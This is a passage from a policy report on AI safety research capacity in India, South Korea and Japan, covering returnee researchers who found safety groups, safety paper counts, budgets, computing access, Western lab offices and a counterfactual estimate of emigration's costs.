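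The biggest gap in the Korean evidence concerns KAIST and Seoul National University, the universities most likely to hire returnees. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* names Oh Hye-yeon of KAIST and Lee Eun-joo of Seoul National University among the guests at the institute's opening. Both directed research centres, but they may not have founded them, and their attendance is weak evidence of what the centres research. If returnees founded both centres, the Korean record would look much more like India's.

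Safety work also happens outside the famous universities. The AiX Lab at Gyeongsang National University, which has produced four master's graduates since 2019, uses mathematical methods to guarantee that systems such as self-driving vehicles behave correctly. Small laboratories like this one get little press coverage, so any list of safety groups probably leaves out several.

#### Japan

Japan's government founded its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024. Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traces the decision to international talks on AI rules and to the British safety summit of November 2023. As in South Korea, the immediate cause seems to have been diplomacy rather than a researcher's return.

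Ryota Kanai, a co-founder of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), returned to Japan after studying and working abroad. SCAI's *Ryota Kanai* (2023) lists a degree from Kyoto University, a doctorate in Utrecht, research training in California and London, and a post in neuroscience at the University of Sussex. He then founded a company, Araya. In 2023 Araya and Conjecture, a London alignment company, ran a two-day conference in Japan for 30 to 40 people. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* describes the aim as getting researchers in Japan interested in alignment.

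Kanai's years in Britain may have made that partnership easier, but we found no account of how it began. He also shares credit for the ALIGN network. Its chair, Takahashi (2024), works at Keio University and the research institute RIKEN, and lists three other directors. The network had about 100 active volunteers at the time. A year later, Hayashi (2025) counted more than 290 community members, though the network was still negotiating with potential staff. His talk reviewed singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that some safety researchers use to study what happens inside a model as it learns.

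Blaine William Rogers, a foreign resident of Japan, founded AI Safety Tokyo. By the group's third year, 100 people had each spent at least two hours in its discussions about AI safety, and a typical seminar drew seven people. The group also organised two international conferences with Rogers's employer, Noeon Research. The conferences brought researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind together with people from Japanese universities.

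AI Safety Tokyo carried on after its founder, Rogers, moved back to Britain in late 2024. It had no full-time staff and no laboratory to replace, so it needed only someone willing to organise seminars. A doctoral programme is much harder to keep going when its founder leaves. AI Safety Tokyo says that many regulars want careers in safety but can't find openings in Japan. It can't award doctorates itself, and has appealed for university staff willing to supervise doctoral students.

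The organisers of the AI Industry Foundation are unknown. The foundation helped AI Safety Tokyo run 14 seminars for business people, which reached 31 new participants. It then closed. Almost the only remaining record of it is a mention in AI Safety Tokyo's report to its funders.

### Returnees who founded nothing

Returnees founded all three of the Indian groups with an identifiable founder. This may be weak evidence that returnees are more likely to found such groups, because many Indian professors in the field may be returnees. If 80 percent of machine-learning professors at leading institutions had trained abroad, three of them picked at random would all be returnees about half the time. Finding the true percentage would require checking the CVs of everyone in those departments.

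Returnees and professors who never left should be compared by the rate at which they start safety groups. Suppose a country has 300 machine-learning professors, 240 returnees and 60 who never left, and that four of the returnees and one of the others start safety groups. Returnees would have started 80 percent of the groups, but the rate would be the same for both kinds of professor, about 1.7 percent.

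The founders of AIM Intelligence were still students when they started it, and most people that young haven't had time to earn a doctorate abroad and come home. A list of start-ups will therefore contain few returnees, even if returnees are excellent founders, while a list of professors will contain many.

Even a fair comparison of rates wouldn't prove that going abroad makes people better at starting groups, because ambitious students may be more likely both to leave and to found something later. The study of returnee managers at an Indian research centre avoided this problem because company rules determined who worked for whom, but no such rule assigns returnees to universities.

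It is hard to tell which returnees will never found a safety group, because some do so many years after returning. Ravindran founded none in his first ten years back, and Kumaraguru also moved into safety from another field. Some people who returned in 2024 will start groups in the 2030s. Others will join existing groups, as Pillutla did, and a count of founders omits them even when they supply much of the expertise.

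Failed attempts are also missing from these case histories. Looking back on his first year, Rogers told AI Safety Tokyo's potential funders that he would have given the group perhaps a 50 percent chance of attracting anyone beyond his immediate friends. If other founders face similar odds, there may be as many small groups that folded after a few meetings, without leaving so much as a website, as there are groups that survived.

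India's government may already hold a better sample. Its safe AI programme received more than 400 proposals in its second round, according to the Press Information Bureau, including many that didn't win funding. If officials checked the lead applicants' CVs, they could see what share were returnees and whether returnees won funding more often. Five years later, they could check which unsuccessful applicants had started a group anyway.

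## What research capacity remains at home

A returnee who wants to start a safety group needs a paid post, students, computing power and funding. These, along with the people already in the field, make up a country's *research capacity*. Paper counts are the only measure of it that is comparable across India, South Korea and Japan. South Korea also has recent figures on budgets, computing power and institute staff, but India and Japan lack comparable ones.

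### Safety papers

The *Research Almanac*, published by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory and last updated in August 2026, counts English-language research papers by subject and country. Its data on safety papers covers 2019 to 2024. A paper counts for a country if at least one author works for an organisation there. A paper by an Indian researcher at Stanford therefore counts for the United States, and also for South Korea if she wrote it with a professor in Seoul.

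ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines safety very broadly. It uses a machine-learning model to pick out papers on safety, security and related concerns, and the model sometimes makes mistakes. The American total of 11,829 papers is 21 percent of the world's, so the world total is about 56,000, or more than 9,000 a year. The 600 or so people who work full-time on technical safety research can't have written most of those.

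ETO also gives a smaller count for each country that seems to cover only highly cited papers (the top tenth of each year's papers by citations). The smaller counts imply a world total of about 5,500, which is close to a tenth of 56,000. Both lists stop at ten countries, so Japan and South Korea each have one figure that is only an upper limit.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Highly cited | Share highly cited |
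|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4% |
| Japan | 931 | 99 at most | 11% at most |
| South Korea | 931 at most | 99 | 11% at least |

India publishes nearly as many safety papers as Britain but has less than a third as many highly cited ones. Its output in 2024 was almost sixteen times that of 2019, so most of its papers have had little time to collect citations. This helps to explain why they average only 13 citations each, compared with 27 for Japan, but not why so few are highly cited, because a paper counts as highly cited if it ranks in the top tenth for its year.

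South Korea has the opposite pattern, with fewer papers but at least an average share that are highly cited. It has as many highly cited papers as India, with about a twenty-eighth of the population. The count leaves out papers without an English title and abstract, which probably lowers the totals for South Korea and Japan more than for India.

None of the three countries has a university or company among the ten organisations with the most safety papers, whether highly cited or not. Stanford had 93 highly cited papers, almost as many as all of South Korea.

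### Supervisors, posts and budgets

Nobody seems to have counted the professors who currently supervise at least one doctorate on safety, though university thesis lists would allow it. According to the case histories, at least four Indian professors have groups that work on safety. The Korean record is too sparse to give even a minimum.

The size of South Korea's National AI Research Lab gives an idea of how many supervisors could take up AI safety research. The consortium started in 2024 and brings together 45 professors' laboratories at KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei and POSTECH, with about 200 graduate students. In *연구가 깊어지는 곳에 인재가 모인다*, its director, Kim Kee-eung (2026), lists three research themes: cheaper ways to train and run models, general-purpose models for robots, and generative models that obey physical laws.

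None of these themes is safety, though some of the work, such as keeping a farm robot reliable when its sensors fail, may touch on it. If one laboratory in ten took up a safety topic, South Korea would gain four or five supervisors and about 20 students. Kim is a returnee with a doctorate from Brown University and a background in reinforcement learning, much like Ravindran at IIT Madras. So a returnee with suitable training can lead a large research programme that has no safety theme.

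Paid safety posts are scarce even at South Korea's national institute. It has six people doing technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The institute's total staff is probably larger. Relative to population, South Korea has about as many evaluators as the United States, and Britain has about 25 times as many, but testing a given model takes as many people in a small country as in a large one.

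South Korea's 2027 budget plan sets aside 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, or 0.3 percent of the science ministry's AI spending. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports that models, computing and data would get 6.149 trillion won, 224 times as much. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024. The 2027 plan would increase safety spending by 36 percent, but spending on models and infrastructure by 116 percent.

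The safety budget also covers deepfakes and ethics assessments, so technical safety research gets less than 27.4 billion won. The AI spending it is compared with includes a single 3.85 trillion won purchase of processors. Without that purchase, the 2027 ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than double the 2024 figure. South Korea's parliament approved the full AI budget on 2 December 2026, leaving the total at about 9.4 trillion won.

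### Computing power open to academics

Safety topics differ in how much computing power they need. A researcher who looks for prompts that trick a chatbot needs little more than an account. Someone who studies the internal workings of an open model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, which a few high-end processors can provide. Testing how different training methods affect a model's honesty can take hundreds of processors, because the researcher may have to train the model many times.

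서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that South Korea will spend 3.85 trillion won on about 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin processors, mainly to build a model that can compete with those of the frontier labs. At that price, 1 percent of the processors would cost 38.5 billion won, more than the whole safety and trust budget.

University laboratories have no guaranteed share of the government's processors. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, quotes Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, who wants the government to publish its allocation rules early and reserve some processors for universities and small companies. He also says researchers must be able to afford the processors and get them when needed. Some academics are already better off. Kim Kee-eung, for example, expects processors that the government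 bought in 2025 to let his consortium run larger experiments.

Academics also need access to the most capable commercial models. Anthropic will give up to 60 of the consortium's researchers, about a quarter of its professors and students, access to its AI model Claude for research that includes safety, evaluation and alignment (Anthropic, 2026). Ordinary access lets them test how Claude behaves, but they would still need an open model and their own processors to study what happens inside a model.

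### Why capacity is low

Emigration is only one possible reason for weak safety research at home. Each of the main explanations predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| People left | Posts stay empty, and capacity is lowest where retention is lowest |
| Few posts exist | Qualified people compete for each post, and many end up in other work |
| Computing power is scarce | Researchers choose cheap topics, and output rises soon after processors arrive |
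| Funders and universities prefer other subjects | AI budgets grow while safety's share stays small or shrinks |

#### South Korea

Emigration can't explain much of South Korea's weakness, because 77 percent of its top researchers work at home. If the rest returned and worked on the same subjects as those who stayed, the number of top researchers at home would rise by about 30 percent, and the safety institute would have about eight evaluators instead of six. Emigration could matter more if safety researchers are more likely to leave than other researchers, but nobody has measured this.

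The budget and the research consortium's themes both fit the idea that funders prefer other subjects. Kim writes that the consortium's professors chose basic research because South Korea can't match richer rivals in computing power and capital. That would have been an equally good reason to choose safety research, much of which needs little computing power.

A shortage of posts also contributes, though it results partly from the same priorities. A public institute pays a new researcher with a doctorate about 54.5 million won, so the government could afford ten more evaluators at that salary for roughly 2 percent of the safety and trust budget.

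The South Korean government might have trouble hiring AI specialists. A new government unit that builds public AI services advertised 26 specialist posts and chose 11 people, four of whom withdrew, as 서 (2026) reports in *개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복*. For 23 of the posts, the usual salary ceiling was below 100 million won, while Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience averaged about 107 million. Emigration could explain the empty posts, but these specialists could just as well have been working for Samsung or NAVER.

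It is harder to judge whether a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle. The institute has much less of it than its counterparts in Britain, the United States and Japan, and AIM Intelligence began with red teaming, which needs relatively little. If universities get a share of the new processors but don't produce more safety research within two or three years, something else must be holding them back.

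#### India

Emigration could matter far more in India, which kept only about a fifth of its top researchers in 2022 and perhaps fewer in 2025. Bringing back everyone who left would multiply the number at home by five or more. India's many little-cited papers could also result from emigration, if it has left too few experienced researchers to guide the many junior ones, but they could instead come from colleges rewarding staff for the number of papers they publish.

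Relative to the number of top researchers it trains, however, India produces slightly more highly cited safety papers than South Korea, even though it keeps far fewer of those researchers. In 2025 about 410 NeurIPS authors had Indian first degrees and about 590 had South Korean ones, yet the two countries have almost the same number of such papers. The comparison is rough, because many people who write safety papers in India probably never publish at NeurIPS, but it suggests that safety research at home depends on more than retention.

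Posts and grants seem scarce too, judging by the many unfunded proposals to the government's safe AI programme, though some applicants may lack the experience to do such work well. Ray describes an Indian strategy focused on using AI in fields such as health care, farming and finance. That focus could favour tests of whether a medical chatbot works in Tamil over research into whether models deceive their developers.

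The explanations also reinforce one another, as Kamakoti's complaint about missing equipment and people suggests. Researchers who return might leave again if they have no processors to work with, and if there is no experienced supervisor, the processors might be used for another subject.

#### Japan

Japan loses few researchers to the United States, and it has more than twice South Korea's population and a better-funded safety institute. But its number of highly cited safety papers is no higher than South Korea's, and members of AI Safety Tokyo report a lack of jobs in the field. Low emigration evidently doesn't create safety jobs by itself.

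### Western labs in Bengaluru, Seoul and Tokyo

Frontier labs have recently opened offices in India and South Korea, so a researcher can now work for one without emigrating, though most of these offices exist to win and support customers.

| Lab and place | Main work | Research team | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Bengaluru | Customers and partnerships | None named | Partners build tests in Indian languages |
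| Anthropic, Seoul | Customers, government and developers | None named | Korean-language evaluation with the national institute |
| Anthropic, Tokyo | Customers and government | None named | Exchange of evaluation methods with the national institute |
| OpenAI, Seoul, Tokyo and India | Sales, customer support and marketing | None found | None found |
| Google DeepMind, Bengaluru | Research on AI agents | Yes | None in the job advert |
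| Google DeepMind, Seoul | AI for science | About ten staff planned | Research with the national institute |

#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office in Tokyo in October 2025. In the company's announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". Anthropic also advertised for a recruiter in Tokyo (*GTM Recruiter, APAC*) to build sales, partnership and customer engineering teams for Japan and South Korea. The Korean team does similar work with companies, government, research institutions and developers, according to Anthropic's page on the head of its Seoul office.

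These offices do have links to safety research. Anthropic agreed with South Korea's science ministry to work with the country's institute on evaluating model safety in Korean. Its agreement with Japan covers exchanging information on evaluation methods (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). Neither agreement requires Anthropic to employ safety researchers in Seoul or Tokyo.

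In India, Anthropic is working with the non-profit Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of how well models handle local tasks in farming and law. Anthropic plans to publish the tests, which would let Indian researchers use them without joining the company. The tests mainly measure performance, but they are also relevant to safety because errors in legal advice can harm people.

OpenAI's alphabetical list of vacancies from July 2026 includes 24 jobs in Seoul, Tokyo or India between "3D Printing Lab Technician" and "Forward Deployed Engineer". All 24 are in sales, customer engineering, support, marketing, law or developer relations, while the openings for research on training AI agents are in San Francisco. Titles that start with "Research" come later in the alphabet, so the rest of the list may include research jobs in Seoul, Tokyo or India. OpenAI opened an office in Delhi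 in August 2025 and planned others in Bengaluru and Mumbai for late 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI for India*.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, does core research in Bengaluru. A job-board advert, *Research Scientist, AQUA, DeepMind*, describes a team that develops new reinforcement learning methods for AI agents and applies them to Gemini, the company's main model. The team aims to make models more capable, and the advert doesn't mention safety.

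Google DeepMind's plans for Seoul centre on science. Its *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) describes an "AI Campus" inside Google's offices, where Korean academics will work with the company on subjects such as biology and weather. The company will also collaborate with South Korea's AI safety institute and may offer internships to Korean students. The Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea* reports that Google DeepMind will send ten employees to the campus.

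#### Do these offices keep talent at home?

A sales office probably has little effect on safety research, since few of its staff would otherwise have supervised PhD students. A research office could both keep researchers in the country and draw them out of universities. Suppose DeepMind hires ten researchers in Bengaluru, of whom six would otherwise have moved to California and four would have become professors in India. India would keep six researchers it would have lost, but its universities would have four fewer supervisors.

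This would look like better retention in counts by location, even though fewer students could find a supervisor. The North American study of AI professors who left for industry suggests that the harm would appear several years later. Part-time university posts for company researchers would reduce that harm. Internships could help or hurt, because a student who spends a summer with DeepMind may bring new methods back to her university or get a job offer abroad.

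### A counterfactual for 100 leavers

How much safety research a country loses depends on what its emigrants would have done at home. Suppose 100 AI researchers leave and 15 of them do safety work abroad. Let *h* be the share of the 100 who would have done safety work had they stayed, and *r* their productivity at home relative to abroad. The home country loses the equivalent of 100 × *h* × *r* safety researchers, and the world gains 15 − (100 × *h* × *r*).

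| Would have done safety work at home | Productivity at home | Loss at home | Change for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2 | +13 |
| 10% | 60% | 6 | +9 |
| 20% | 80% | 16 | −1 |

The numbers are invented, but current conditions look more like the first row than the last. In the last row, more people would have worked on safety at home than abroad, which is unlikely when the field has so little funding and so few jobs. ETO estimates that safety, even broadly defined, makes up only about 2 percent of AI research worldwide. The 5 percent in the first row would mean that about a third of those who work on safety abroad would also have done so at home.

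The estimate of the world's gain may still be too high, because someone else might have taken the emigrants' jobs. MATS makes one offer for every 18 applicants, so the field isn't short of candidates. If the replacements had done 80 percent as much good work, the 15 emigrants would have added only 3 researchers' worth of work. The world would then gain 1 researcher's worth in the first row and lose 13 in the last.

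Replacement can reduce the loss at home too. If the home country has a fixed number of safety posts and other good candidates for them, someone else fills each post a leaver would have held. If the replacements are 80 percent as productive as the leavers, the loss in the first row falls from 2 to 0.4. If the country has money for posts but nobody qualified to fill them, the full loss of 2 remains.

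The calculation also leaves out supervision. One of the five who would have worked on safety at home might have become a professor and trained a dozen others, though emigrants can train people abroad as well. The effects of the 85 who don't work on safety are left out too. Some of them may help labs build more capable models sooner, and if that makes AI more dangerous, the world's gain is smaller than calculated.

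### Global benefit and local loss

People who welcome this emigration can argue that safety research helps people far beyond the place where it is done. If a Korean researcher in San Francisco finds a way to make Claude more honest, users in Seoul benefit too. She may be unable to do this work elsewhere, because it requires the lab's unreleased models and colleagues who understand them. Kim writes that knowledge crosses borders more easily than data or computing power, and that sharing it doesn't use it up.

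A foreign lab's safety team works on its own company's models. South Korea plans to spend trillions of won on its own frontier model, which researchers at a foreign lab such as Anthropic have no duty to test. People in South Korea will have to find the model's faults, and they will need much the same skills as the researchers who left.

Countries also need experts to check the foreign systems they use. India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which also powers a new national helpline that gives people updates on their court cases in Indian languages. Someone could lose a case because of a mistranslated hearing date. A tester who knows Marathi and the Indian courts is more likely to notice the error than an engineer in California, and an Anthropic employee may not be free to criticise the company in public.

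Outsiders can sometimes get close access to a lab without joining it. Anthropic is giving a team from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. A Korean or Indian team could ask for the same arrangement, but it would need people experienced enough to use it well.

The counterfactual counts a safety researcher in London and one in Seoul as equally valuable, but two evaluators are 1 percent of Britain's total and a third of South Korea's. In the first row of the table, emigration would do more harm than good only if a safety researcher at home were worth more than 7.5 times as much as one abroad. That seems unlikely for the fourth interpretability researcher at a university, but it may be true of the only person in a ministry who can tell whether a company's safety tests are any good.
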